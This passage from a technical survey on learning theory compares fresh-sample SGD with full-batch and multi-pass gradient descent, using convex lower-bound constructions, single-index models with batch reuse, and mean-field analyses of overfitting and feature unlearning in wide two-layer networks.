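The tracking proofs so far give only upper bounds on the distance between the runs. Lower bounds on the error in specific problems show that reusing examples can either hurt or help. On some convex losses, fresh-sample SGD succeeds while full-batch gradient descent with the same number of examples overfits badly. On some single-index problems, a network that reuses a small batch finds the hidden direction with far fewer examples than fresh-sample SGD needs.

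### A convex loss on which full-batch descent overfits

The convex results are for stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, its gradient has bounded length, and the weights stay in a ball of radius 1. The dimension d can be arbitrarily large, and the loss may have kinks, like the absolute value |w| at zero. At a kink, gradient descent uses a subgradient, which in one dimension is any slope between those on the two sides. Fresh-sample SGD with a step size of about 1/√n reaches an excess risk of about 1/√n after one pass over n examples. This rate holds in any dimension, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate.

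Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, constructed a loss on which full-batch gradient descent does much worse. In a simplified version, each example z is a list of d coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the loss has three terms:

f(w; z) = Σₖ z(k)w(k)² + γ v_z · w + max(0, w(1), …, w(d)).

Here γ is a tiny positive number, and v_z(k) equals −1 when z(k) = 0 and n when z(k) = 1. The population risk gives every squared coordinate a weight of 1/2, so its minimizer is very close to w = 0, where training starts.

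Suppose there are n = 20 examples and d = 21 million coordinates. The probability that a given coordinate is 0 in all 20 examples is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so the sample has about 20 such "bad" coordinates. The squared term of the training loss does not depend on the weights at these coordinates, so those weights can be large without increasing the training error.

On the first full-batch step, only the middle term has a gradient. Averaged over the sample, v_z is −1 in the bad coordinates and at least 1/20 in the others, so the step moves the bad coordinates slightly above zero and the others slightly below. From then on, the last term has a slope of 1 along the largest positive coordinate, which is always a bad one. Each step pushes one bad coordinate down to about −η, and nothing in the training loss pulls it back. With η = 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, all 20 bad coordinates are at −0.22 after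 about 20 more steps. The training loss is still almost zero, but the population risk is about 20 × ½ × 0.05 = 0.5.

Over the whole distribution, v_z averages 9.5 in every coordinate. Gradient descent on the population risk therefore moves every coordinate slightly below zero, the last term stays at zero, and the weights hardly change. Fresh-sample SGD displaces some coordinates, but each new example has z(k) = 1 with probability 1/2 in any given coordinate, so the squared term soon pulls a displaced coordinate back.

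The full construction modifies the squared term so that the excess risk grows with the length of the weight vector instead of its square. With t again the number of steps multiplied by η, Amir, Koren and Livni prove that for every η and t there is a loss on which the excess risk of full-batch descent is at least of order

√(ηt) + 1/t,

until it reaches a constant. The term 1/t is the cost of stopping too early. To bring both terms below a target ε, t must be at least about 1/ε and η at most about ε³, which takes t/η = 1/ε⁴ steps. SGD needs about 1/ε² steps. For ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, this is 10,000 steps against 100.

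Penalising large weights does not remove the gap between reused and fresh samples. The exact minimiser of the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the squared length of the weights has an excess risk of about 1/√n. But Amir, Koren and Livni show that a standard version of gradient descent on this penalised loss still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, because it must get within about ε² of the minimum penalised loss.

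*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the lower bound to every method that uses the training data only through the training loss and its full-batch gradient. These methods still need 1/ε⁴ steps with momentum, adaptive step sizes, added random noise or any penalty chosen independently of the data, and even access to the second derivatives of the training loss does not help. In the paper's construction, the first full-batch gradient contains the direction of a good solution, but random features of the sample obscure it. SGD avoids this problem because each step uses the gradient of a single example, which a full-batch method never has.

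### Matching upper bounds and the effect of kinks

The lower bounds match upper bounds from algorithmic stability, which limits how much the trained model changes when one example is swapped. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, prove that for gradients of length at most 1, swapping one example moves the weights of full-batch descent by at most

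4(√(ηt) + t/n),

and that no bound of a smaller order holds for every loss. Adding the cost of early stopping gives an excess risk of at most order √(ηt) + t/n + 1/t.

The term t/n comes from the swapped example, and smooth losses have it too. The term √(ηt) comes from kinks. A gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart if η is small enough, but a step across a kink can. On the loss |w|, a step of 0.1 takes the weights 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, so their distance grows from 0.02 to 0.18. For two weight vectors w and w′ with subgradients g and g′, the squared distance after one step is

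‖w − w′‖² − 2η(g − g′)·(w − w′) + η²‖g − g′‖².

Convexity ensures that the middle term never increases the distance, and the last term is at most 4η². So after t/η steps, the kinks have added at most 4ηt to the squared distance, or 2√(ηt) to the distance. For a fixed training time t, this growth vanishes as the step size goes to zero.

The table shows the resulting orders of magnitude for n = 10,000 examples, with constants set to one.

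| Procedure | Step size | Training time | Single-example gradients | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-sample SGD | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Full-batch descent | 0.01 | 100 | 100 million | 1 |
| Full-batch descent | 0.000001 | 100 | 1 trillion | 0.03 |

Instability alone does not cause overfitting. Bassily and colleagues also show that SGD with the usual step size is unstable, yet it has the best possible excess risk after one pass. A full-batch run fails only if the instability moves the weights towards a point that fits the sample but does badly on the population.

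### Smaller dimensions and a second pass

The construction with bad coordinates needs more than 2ⁿ dimensions, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 examples. This left open whether full-batch descent could avoid this failure once n exceeded some multiple of log d. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, ruled this out with a problem whose dimension is of order n². With the usual step size of about 1/√n and n steps, full-batch descent on this problem has at least constant excess risk with probability at least 1/6.

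Their proof replaces the coordinates with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, since a space of about n dimensions can hold exponentially many of them. Gradient steps along such directions interfere with each other, so the construction uses many separate copies of the space, and gradient descent takes one step in each. Another term in the loss makes gradient descent encode the training set in the weights. The gradient at those weights then points in a direction that fits the sample but fails on the population. Their loss is differentiable, so the failure does not depend on an unlucky choice of subgradient.

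Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the dimension further. With the usual step size, the worst-case excess risk of full-batch descent is of order

d/n + 1/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. This is also the rate for the worst possible minimiser of the training loss, so in the worst case gradient descent is no better than an arbitrary method that fits the data. For n = 10,000 and constants set to one, the rate is about 0.02 for d = 100 and 0.11 for d = 1,000, and it reaches a constant at d = 10,000. Fresh-sample SGD stays at about 0.01 in all three cases.

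These results concern full-batch descent, which uses the whole sample from the first step. SGD can fail in a similar way once it repeats examples. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) proves that the step size that is optimal for one pass can give a constant excess risk after just one more. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order √(ηt) + 1/t, as for full-batch descent with up to about n² steps. The paper's problem has about 500 weights per example, and the result holds whether or not SGD reshuffles the examples between passes.

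This cannot happen during the first pass, because each new example is independent of the weights. By the end of that pass, though, the weights can contain a record of the whole training set, which then influences the updates in the second pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the overfitting develops within the second pass. They also prove that after a single pass, the training error of SGD can exceed its minimum by a constant. The generalisation gap is then large, even though the test error is as low as any method can guarantee.

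A tiny step size removes the kink term, but training for too long can still raise the excess risk. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem with six weights per example in which the training loss has a single minimiser, whose excess risk is constant with probability at least 1/2. Every point whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum also fails in this way. They also show that the excess risk of full-batch descent can be at least of order √(t/n^1.5). For n = 10,000, this is 0.1 at t = 10,000 and reaches a constant at t = 1,000,000. The upper bound of t/n already reaches a constant at t = 10,000, so it is still unknown exactly when long training becomes harmful.

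### From constructed losses to ordinary problems

In all these constructions, the loss is designed to make reuse fail. In the example with coin flips, the middle term contains the number of examples, and its only purpose is to mark the bad coordinates. Burla and Livni point out that their result covers all minimisers of one particular problem and does not mean that typical convex problems behave this way. Given the lower bounds, no proof that uses only convexity and bounded gradients can guarantee that full-batch descent with the usual step size does well on new data.

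The constants also limit what the theorems imply for datasets of ordinary size. With the usual step size and a very large d, Livni's lower bound on the excess risk is about 0.000007, for a loss that can vary by up to 8 over the ball. The theorem of Schliserman and colleagues applies only to runs of more than about 10 million steps. At that length, with as many examples as steps, the dimension in the theorem is about 2 × 10¹⁶. The true errors could be much larger than these proofs guarantee, and the failures could begin at much smaller sizes.

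Many standard problems provably escape the lower bounds. In a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine, the loss on each example depends on the weights only through one number, w · x. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, prove that for these models full-batch descent needs only about 1/ε² steps, as SGD does. Their proof compares the empirical run directly with the population run. For any convex loss with gradients of length at most 1, they show that the expected distance between the two runs' weights is at most of order

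t/√n + √(ηt).

The proof uses the gradient error only along the population path, where it is typically at most 1/√n in any dimension. With n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and t = 100, both terms equal 1, so the empirical run stays within order-one distance of the population run. For linear models with inputs of length at most 1, the training and population risks differ by at most about 2/√n times the radius throughout any fixed ball of that size. Staying within order-one distance of the population run is therefore enough for a small excess risk.

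The same distance bound holds for the losses on which full-batch gradient descent fails. For those losses, the empirical and population risks are not uniformly close inside the ball, so a point at distance one from the population run can fit the training set perfectly and still do badly on new data.

Smoothness helps even when the loss is not linear in this sense, because it removes the kink term. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that the remaining bound, 1/t + t/n, cannot be improved for smooth convex losses in general. It is smallest at t = √n, so with 10,000 examples, 100 full-batch steps of size 1 are enough to reach an excess risk of about 0.02. In their lower-bound example, sampling error moves a single weight away from its best value by about η/√n at each step. Burla and Livni object that this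 example leaves the weights unbounded, so the losses can become arbitrarily large.

If one set of weights minimises the loss on every example at once, as with noiseless labels in a model that can represent the target, the worst-case excess risk falls to about 1/t + 1/n + t/n² for t up to about n. At t = n = 10,000 this is 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the error does not rise again with longer training, and they support this with analyses of one-dimensional convex problems and linear regression. Ordinary deep networks have non-convex losses, so none of these guarantees applies to them directly. Amir, Carmon and colleagues cite several experiments in which small-batch SGD generalises better than large-batch training, but those experiments do not show that constructions like these are the reason.

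### Targets whose direction is hard to find

Single-index models, whose labels y = φ(u · x) depend on a hidden direction u, can reverse the comparison. When the inputs are standard normal vectors, the difficulty depends on how φ breaks down into Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are

z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard normal z, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and any φ of finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent k is the lowest degree with a non-zero weight in that sum. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for z² and 3 for the cubic Hermite polynomial z³ − 3z. It is 1 for z³, because z³ equals that cubic polynomial plus 3z.

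Consider a neuron with a unit weight vector w, and let c = u · w be its alignment with the hidden direction. The degree-j Hermite polynomial in u · x has a correlation proportional to c^j with the degree-j Hermite polynomial in w · x, and no correlation with those of other degrees. The correlation between the label and the neuron's output therefore starts with a term proportional to c^k, and the part of the population gradient that increases the alignment is proportional to c^(k−1). At a random start, c is about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000, so for k = 3 this part of the gradient is about 0.001.

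The population run has no noise, so it can still follow this weak signal. With constants set to one, the alignment grows as dc/dt = c², so it rises from 0.03 to about 0.5 by t = 30. By t = 15 it has only about doubled. A neuron that starts at −0.03 moves towards zero and gets stuck there.

Noise limits the step size of fresh-sample SGD. The gradient on one example has length about √d and points almost entirely in directions unrelated to u. In a step of size η followed by rescaling w to length one, this noise reduces c by about η²dc/2, while the signal increases it by about ηc^(k−1). At c = 1/√d, the increase exceeds the reduction only if η is at most about d^(−k/2). If k is at least 3, the search takes a training time of about d^((k−2)/2). Dividing this time by the step size gives about d^(k−1) steps, each of which uses a new example. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, η is about 0.00003, and the run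 needs about a million examples to estimate the 1,000 coordinates of u.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) proved in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that the information exponent determines this scaling. They found that, except in the simplest problems, the initial search uses nearly all the data, and that the descent is rapid once the alignment is clearly above chance.

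### A second step on the same batch

The population gradient of the squared loss depends on the labels only through the average of y multiplied by functions of x. For k = 3, the average of yx is zero, so a neuron that starts near w = 0 learns nothing from it. A nonlinear function of the label can contain much more information. With φ(z) = z³ − 3z, the label has the opposite sign to z when |z| is below √3 and the same sign when |z| is above √3, and the two ranges cancel in the average of yx. But |y| is at most 2 when |z| is below √3, so any label with |y| > 2 must come from an input with |z| > 2 and has the same sign as z.

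Suppose we replace each label y by its sign when |y| > 2 and by zero otherwise, multiply by x, and average over the examples. The resulting vector has a mean of 0.108 along u and only noise in the other directions. The table gives its approximate alignment with u for d = 1,000 and noiseless labels.

| Examples | Average of yx | Average with the transformed label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
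| 3,000 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

This function was chosen by hand, with knowledge of φ. But Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, show that two gradient steps on the same batch transform the labels automatically. Consider a neuron with activation s and weights close to zero, and count only the part of the gradient that contains the labels. The first step on n examples sets w to ηs′(0) times the average of yx. On training example i, the neuron's input is then

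w · xᵢ = ηs′(0) · [yᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n + (1/n) Σ yⱼ(xⱼ · xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the other examples j. Since ‖xᵢ‖² is about d, the first term in the brackets is about yᵢd/n. The sum behaves like random noise of size √(d/n), multiplied by the typical size of a label.

The second step multiplies each example's contribution yᵢxᵢ by s′(w · xᵢ), which now depends on yᵢ, so the gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label even though the loss is squared loss. Expanding s′ in powers of its argument gives terms proportional to y²x and y³x. For k = 3, the average of y²z is zero by symmetry, but the average of y³z is 324. On a fresh example, the neuron's input lacks the term yᵢd/n and contains no information about the new label.

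Dandi and colleagues prove that when n is proportional to d, two steps on one batch give a constant alignment with u for a broad class of targets, if the activation meets some technical conditions. In their simulations with d = 5,000, n = 15,000 and a target with k = 3, a single ReLU neuron reached a clearly non-zero alignment after two steps on the same batch. It learned nothing when each step used a new batch of 15,000 examples.

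Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, build on this early alignment to guarantee low test error. Their algorithm trains the first layer using SGD that reuses each minibatch, then trains the second layer to fit φ. It can learn any polynomial φ from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. The comparison with other methods below is for a cubic target with k = 3 and ignores constants.

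| Method | Order of examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, including lazy networks | d³ | 1 billion |
| Fresh-sample SGD | d² | 1 million |
| Fresh-sample SGD on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| SGD with reused batches | d | 1,000, times logarithmic factors |

The logarithmic factors could matter at this size. For d = 1,000, (log d)⁴ is about 2,300, and a factor that large would cancel the whole advantage over fresh-sample SGD. Experiments suggest that the advantage is real. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on a target with k = 3, taking 16,384 gradient steps on one fixed batch, and reached a low test error with n roughly proportional to d. Fresh-sample SGD did not find the direction even with on the order of d² examples. The experiment used ordinary ReLU activations, whereas the theorem requires specially chosen polynomial activations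 and trains the two layers separately.

### Limits of the gain

Reusing samples cannot help much if the label contains no information about the sign of z. With φ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the inputs z and −z have the same label, so every function of the label is uncorrelated with z. Dandi and colleagues prove that, as d grows, gradient descent on a batch of order d cannot find the direction of an even target like this one in any finite number of steps. In their simulations with this target, gradient descent failed with both reused and fresh batches.

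The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any function of the label can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. Targets that are not polynomials can have larger values. For a generative exponent p above 2, the guarantee of Lee and colleagues requires about d^(p−1) examples, which is the formula for fresh-sample SGD with p in place of k. An even polynomial needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, but training has to last longer than a fixed number of steps.

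Full-batch training can still have an advantage on even targets. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that full-batch descent needs fewer examples than one-pass SGD on targets with a generative exponent of 2. Transforming the labels cannot explain this, because it would not change the logarithmic factor in the number of examples. At d = 1,000, a factor of log d is about 7, compared with the factor of 1,000 between d² and d for k = 3.

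*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary one-pass SGD needs at least roughly d^(k−1) steps for k of at least 2, so the extra samples needed when each example is used only once do not come from the small step sizes and rescaled weights in the analysis by Ben Arous and colleagues. However, *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate can determine whether the information exponent or the generative exponent governs SGD.

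It is less clear whether reusing samples helps gradient flow on a fixed training set. The same 2025 paper notes that the best known guarantees for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though the flow uses the same examples throughout. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow to also benefit from reuse, because the neurons' inputs on the training examples should develop a similar dependence on the labels, but they prove the gain only for discrete steps.

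In the example with k = 3 and d = 1,000, the empirical run can learn faster than the population run because its gradients differ from the population gradients. Two population steps of size 1 raise the alignment only from about 0.032 to 0.034, while two steps on a suitable batch of a few thousand examples can raise it to a constant. A large distance between the runs is therefore not in itself a failure. If the batch grows to 10 million examples and the step size stays the same, d/n falls to 0.0001, and the labels hardly affect the neuron's inputs. The first two steps then nearly match those of the population run, and the early advantage disappears.

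## Wide two-layer networks at short and long training times

The tracking proofs for nonlinear networks cover training only until soon after the network learns its target, long before it memorises the label noise. Montanari and Urbani calculate the whole course of training for the two-layer network from the first section, f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ · x). Gradient flow trains both layers on n fixed examples, with every output weight starting at the same value a. The inputs are standard normal in d dimensions, and the labels follow a single-index model with noise of variance τ².

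The ratio α = n/(md) stays fixed as the network grows, so a wider network is trained on more examples. With α = 0.3, every network has about 3.3 weights per example. The loss is half the squared error.

Montanari and Urbani multiply the gradient by n/d, so one unit of their time is n/d units of ordinary training time. This compensates for the factor 1/m in front of the network, which shrinks each neuron's gradient as the network widens. A neuron then moves at a speed proportional to α, whatever the width. All times in this section are in these units.

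### Reducing training to a few averages

Their method, dynamical mean-field theory from statistical physics, replaces the weights with a few averages that stop being random as n and d go to infinity. These include the common output weight a(t), the alignment v(t) = u · wᵢ(t) with the hidden direction, and the correlations wᵢ(t) · wⱼ(s) between neurons at times t and s. They also include response functions, which measure how a small change to a neuron at one time affects the neurons later. Because all neurons start alike, the number of equations does not grow with m.

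The equations are closed, meaning that the current and past values of the averages determine their later values. The past values appear because the run reuses its examples, as in Han and Xu's state evolution.

The network's error on example j, yⱼ − f(xⱼ), is a random function of the weights. In one step of their analysis, Montanari and Urbani approximate these n random functions with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. At fixed weights this leaves the test error unchanged, because the expected squared error depends only on the mean and covariance. However, it can alter the path that training takes. Exact equations without the replacement exist, but they are harder to analyse for large m.

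Montanari and Urbani's analysis for large m also lacks a proof. They first let n and d go to infinity and then let m grow. They propose how each average scales with m, check that the proposal solves the equations to leading order, and compare it with numerical solutions.

### Why fitting noise takes large output weights

In the simplest case, the labels are pure noise, yⱼ = εⱼ. The best prediction is then zero, and any training error below τ²/2 is overfitting.

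Gaussian complexity limits how well a network can fit such labels. To define it, we draw a standard normal number gⱼ for each example and choose the network's weights to make the average of gⱼf(xⱼ) as large as possible. The Gaussian complexity is the expected value of this maximum. A network that fits the labels εⱼ = τgⱼ exactly makes this average equal to τ times the mean of gⱼ², which is about τ, so an exact fit requires a Gaussian complexity of at least about τ.

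For a single linear neuron w · x, the best w points along the sum of the vectors gⱼxⱼ, and the maximum is about √(d/n). A network's output is an average of its neurons' outputs multiplied by their output weights, so it can exceed the best neuron by at most a factor of the average |aᵢ|. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett gives the corresponding bound for general activations,

complexity ≤ L · (average |aᵢ|) · √(d/n),

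where L depends only on the activation. To fit the noise, the average output weight must therefore be at least (τ/L)√(n/d), which equals (τ/L)√(αm).

With m = 10,000, α = 0.3, and τ = L = 1, the ratio n/d is 3,000 and the average output weight must be at least 55. A lazy initialization with a = √m = 100 satisfies this, but a mean-field initialization with a = 1 is far below it.

The bound depends on the number of neurons only through n/d. Montanari and Urbani demonstrate this with a second calculation, in which they hold every output weight at 1 and let the width grow without limit while n/d stays fixed. For the activation they test, with τ = 1, gradient flow fits pure noise only if n/d is below about 1.18. With 1,000 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, even a network with a million neurons, or 500,000 weights per example, would not fit the noise.

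### How long memorising takes

The same quantities give a rough estimate of the time needed. With constants set to one, the strongest correlation that a neuron's output can have with the noise is τ√(d/n), or 0.018 in the example. An output weight grows at α times this correlation, about 0.0055 per unit of time. The vector wᵢ turns towards the noise at this rate multiplied by a, because a neuron with a larger output weight has a larger effect on the loss.

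| Estimate for m = 10,000 | Mean-field start, a = 1 | Lazy start, a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for neurons to turn towards the noise | 180 | 2 |
| Time for output weights to reach 55 | 10,000 | already there |

These times are of order √m and m for the mean-field start and of order 1 for the lazy start, in agreement with the full theory. From a mean-field start, the neurons first move slightly, until their weight vectors add up to nearly zero, which cancels the linear part of the output. At times of order √m, each neuron turns substantially, almost independently of the others, but the training error stays close to τ²/2. The output weights then grow in proportion to t/√m. For one of the activations in the paper, the predicted growth rate is the 0.0055 used above.

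At times of order m, the output weights reach order √m and the training error falls to zero. The output weights grow so slowly that the training error at each moment is close to the value it would reach if they were frozen at their current size. They stop growing when they are just large enough for gradient flow to fit the labels, so their final size is close to the smallest that allows interpolation.

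With the lazy initialization a = γ√m, the network fits the noise at times of order 1 only if γ is above a threshold, which lies between 0 and 1 when τ = 1 and α is below 1. Below the threshold, the training error levels off, and the output weights need a time of order m to grow large enough to fit the noise.

### Learning the hidden direction first

Adding a signal gives the mean-field network something to learn before it can memorise. Suppose that the target and the activation are both φ(z) = 0.95z + (z³ − 3z)/6. The linear part of the target has variance 0.9 and the cubic part has variance 1/6. Define h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6. For a mean-field start, when n, d and m are large and t is of order 1, the theory reduces to two equations:

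dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)(h′(v) − a·v·h′(v²))

da/dt = α(h(v) − a·h(v²)).

These equations contain no memory terms and no label noise. They describe the population run in the mean-field limit that Mei and colleagues studied, so the training and test errors coincide. For α = 0.3, starting from a = 1 and v = 0, solving them numerically gives an alignment of 0.58 at t = 3.3 and 0.80 at t = 10. The excess test error falls from 0.53 at the start to 0.10 and then 0.01 at those two times. Both v and a eventually converge to 1, where the only remaining test error comes from label noise.

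From a lazy start with a = √m, the network learns the best linear fit to the target by a time of order 1/m, while its weights have barely moved. The test error then stalls at the sum of half the noise variance, half the variance of the target's still-unlearned cubic part, and a term from the random nonlinear function that the initial weights computed.

At times of order 1, the neurons turn substantially, but at right angles to the hidden direction. The network memorises the missing cubic part as if it were additional label noise, along with the real noise. The training error drops to zero while the test error does not change, much as in the second stage of kernel regression. The table gives the predicted errors in the limit of large m for τ = 0.3 and α = 0.3.

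| After times of order | Mean-field, training | Mean-field, test | Lazy, training | Lazy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1/m | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.21 |
| m | 0 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.21 |

Widening a lazy network can increase its test error. When the activation and target have a quadratic part, the test error in the numerical solutions rises toward its infinite-width limit as the network widens, with a gap of about 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani suggest that the neurons' small alignment with the hidden direction is enough for a finite-width network to learn some of the quadratic part.

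### How the network loses what it learned

In the last row of the table, the mean-field network's test error has nearly tripled. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". It begins slowly, as the first correction to the mean-field equations raises a in proportion to t/m and lowers v at a matching rate. The output weights then grow to order √m, and v falls to order 1/√m.

Throughout the last stage, the product a·v stays close to 1. The linear signal in the output is proportional to a·v, and the cubic signal is proportional to a·v³. With a = 50 and v = 0.02, a·v is 1 and a·v³ is 0.0004. The network therefore keeps the linear part of the target and loses the cubic part, while the neurons spread out in other directions to fit the noise. Its final test error is that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

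Between times of order 1 and order m, the test error stays roughly constant, so the stopping time does not have to be precise. With m = 10,000, memorising the noise takes about three orders of magnitude longer than learning the direction.

Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study the same loss of features in infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with large-batch SGD. They also find that the first layer aligns quickly while the second layer changes slowly. The direction of this slow drift determines whether unlearning occurs. A strong leading nonlinear term in the data causes unlearning, and the initial scale of the second-layer weights can mitigate it. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, however, larger starting weights, of order √m, can prevent the network from learning the features at all.

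### What the proofs cover

Two theorems about the actual network, without the Gaussian replacement, support the early part of this account. Both assume a mean-field start. The first limits how fast output weights can grow. Under gradient flow the training error never rises, so the force on each output weight is bounded, and a(t) is at most a₀ + a₁t, where a₀ is the starting value and a₁ does not depend on m. If the activation is bounded, then with high probability the test error exceeds the training error by at most

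C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m.

The square appears because the loss is quadratic in the network's output. The bound is small as long as t is much smaller than m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, while the predicted overfitting time is 10,000. Much of the difference arises because the proof lets the output weights grow at a constant rate throughout, whereas the predicted rate falls to about 1/√m when only noise is left to fit.

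The second theorem compares the run with the mean-field equations. Its proof uses the recursion for the distance between two runs and gradient concentration over all networks whose average |aᵢ| is at most A. The largest gradient error of any neuron is of order A√(log m/m), in units where a neuron's speed is of order 1. For m = 10,000 and A = 1 this is about 0.03, even though the network has more weights than examples. The error is small because, as in the bound of Mei and colleagues, only the number of weights per neuron matters, and n/d = αm is large.

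Errors can still grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to A². Since A grows at most linearly in time, the exponent is of order t³, so the total error stays small only while t³ is below a constant times log m. The theorem therefore holds up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3), about 2 for m = 10,000 if the constant is one. Up to that time, the alignments and output weights differ from their mean-field values on average by little more than 1/√m + 1/√d.

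The evidence that overfitting begins at times of order m, and that unlearning occurs, comes from the approximate theory and simulations; neither theorem shows either claim. Montanari and Urbani trained real two-layer networks with SGD, on pure noise with τ = 0.6 and on a single-index model with τ = 0.3, α = 0.3 and 200 input dimensions. On pure noise, the output weights stayed near their starting value until a time that increased with m, and the training error began to fall at about the same time. Plotting a/√m against t/m made the curves for different widths approximately coincide, as the theory predicts, and the measured values agreed well with the equations.

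This is good evidence for the predicted order of events, since the simulations used neither gradient flow nor Gaussian errors. But it covers only synthetic data with a known structure, and the numerical solutions did not reach large enough widths to show how long the final transition takes when there is a signal.

### Which extra parameters bring overfitting forward

Montanari and Urbani conclude that overfitting starts later in larger networks, but their larger networks are also trained on more examples. The estimates above help separate the two effects. From a mean-field start, learning the hidden direction takes a time of about 1/α and memorising noise takes about m, so memorising takes about αm times as long. This ratio equals n/d, which doesn't depend on the width.

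By this estimate, adding neurons to a mean-field network with a fixed dataset does not change when overfitting occurs relative to learning, while adding examples delays it. The calculation with frozen output weights supports this, because at fixed n/d both the time to fit pure noise and 1/α grow in proportion to m.

Large initial output weights make a network overfit sooner. A network that starts with a of order √m, above the threshold, fits the noise at times of order 1, before it has learned the nonlinear part of the target. Having more weights per example also makes a network overfit sooner when the cause is a shortage of examples, which lowers n/d. The number of weights per example is still a poor guide to the departure time, because two networks with 3.3 weights per example can have departure times that differ by a factor of m, depending on their initialization.

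### Targets that are as hard to fit as noise

The long delay also depends on the target. A target with a single hidden direction needs output weights of order 1, far smaller than those needed to fit noise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies a target without this advantage. Another network generates the labels. The widths of both networks grow in proportion to d, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d². All neurons square their inputs, so training amounts to recovering a d × d matrix Z*, as in the earlier section on matrix recovery.

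In this setting the ratio n/(md) is also constant, but the target is much more complex. If we rewrite each of its neurons with a direction of length one, the output weight is about √d. Fitting noise requires output weights of order √(n/d), which is also of order √d. Learning the target and memorising noise therefore need networks of similar complexity, so Bartlett's bound does not suggest that one happens long before the other.

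The equations that Martin and colleagues derive allow a comparison of speeds. If W is the matrix of weights, the population run without a penalty on the weights follows dW/dt = 2(Z* − WWᵀ)W. With finite data, a random symmetric matrix G is added to Z*, and the equation also gains memory terms. The size of G depends on the model's current error and on the variance Δ of the label noise. Ignoring the memory terms, its largest eigenvalue is about

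√(2(E + Δ/2)d²/n),

where E is the squared distance between WWᵀ and Z*, divided by d. Suppose n = d², and Z* has eigenvalues of order 1. At the start, with E = 1 and little label noise, the largest eigenvalue of G is about 1.4, so the run is drawn towards sampling error as strongly as towards the target. If the network then learned the target exactly, label noise of variance 0.1 would still leave an eigenvalue of about 0.32. Noise directions would grow about a third as fast as the signal did, and this ratio does not shrink as the network gets larger. It falls to about 0.03 with 100 times as many examples.

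This estimate suggests that overfitting need not occur on a separate timescale from learning here, although the paper does not derive when training departs from gradient descent on the population risk. Martin and colleagues report numerical evidence of overfitting during training. With noisy labels and a penalty on large weights, their theory also predicts double descent. As examples are added, the test error rises near the point where the network can just interpolate the data, then falls again. They use a Gaussian approximation similar to Montanari and Urbani's, support it with simulations at d = 100, and leave some steps unproved.

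In this model, gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the penalised training loss when the network's width is above a certain threshold, which is smaller than d. Narrower networks can end at a higher loss.

A network can also overfit before it learns the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani assume that the target has a linear part, which gives the neurons a direction to follow from the start. Phase retrieval targets have no linear part, like the even targets in the previous section, because the labels depend only on the absolute value of u · x. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two phases of training on such targets. The network only overfits at times of order 1, and it learns the hidden direction at times of order log d. The two phases are hard to tell apart at moderate d because log d grows so slowly.

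The paper's experiments train a neuron with the GELU activation, a smooth version of ReLU, on noiseless phase retrieval with d = 5,000. The predicted threshold for learning is n/d ≈ 6. At n/d = 5, the neuron's alignment with the hidden direction stays near zero throughout training. Just above the threshold, the test error improves long after the training error, as in grokking, and the delay gets longer as n/d approaches the threshold. At n/d = 50, the neuron learns quickly with almost no generalisation gap.

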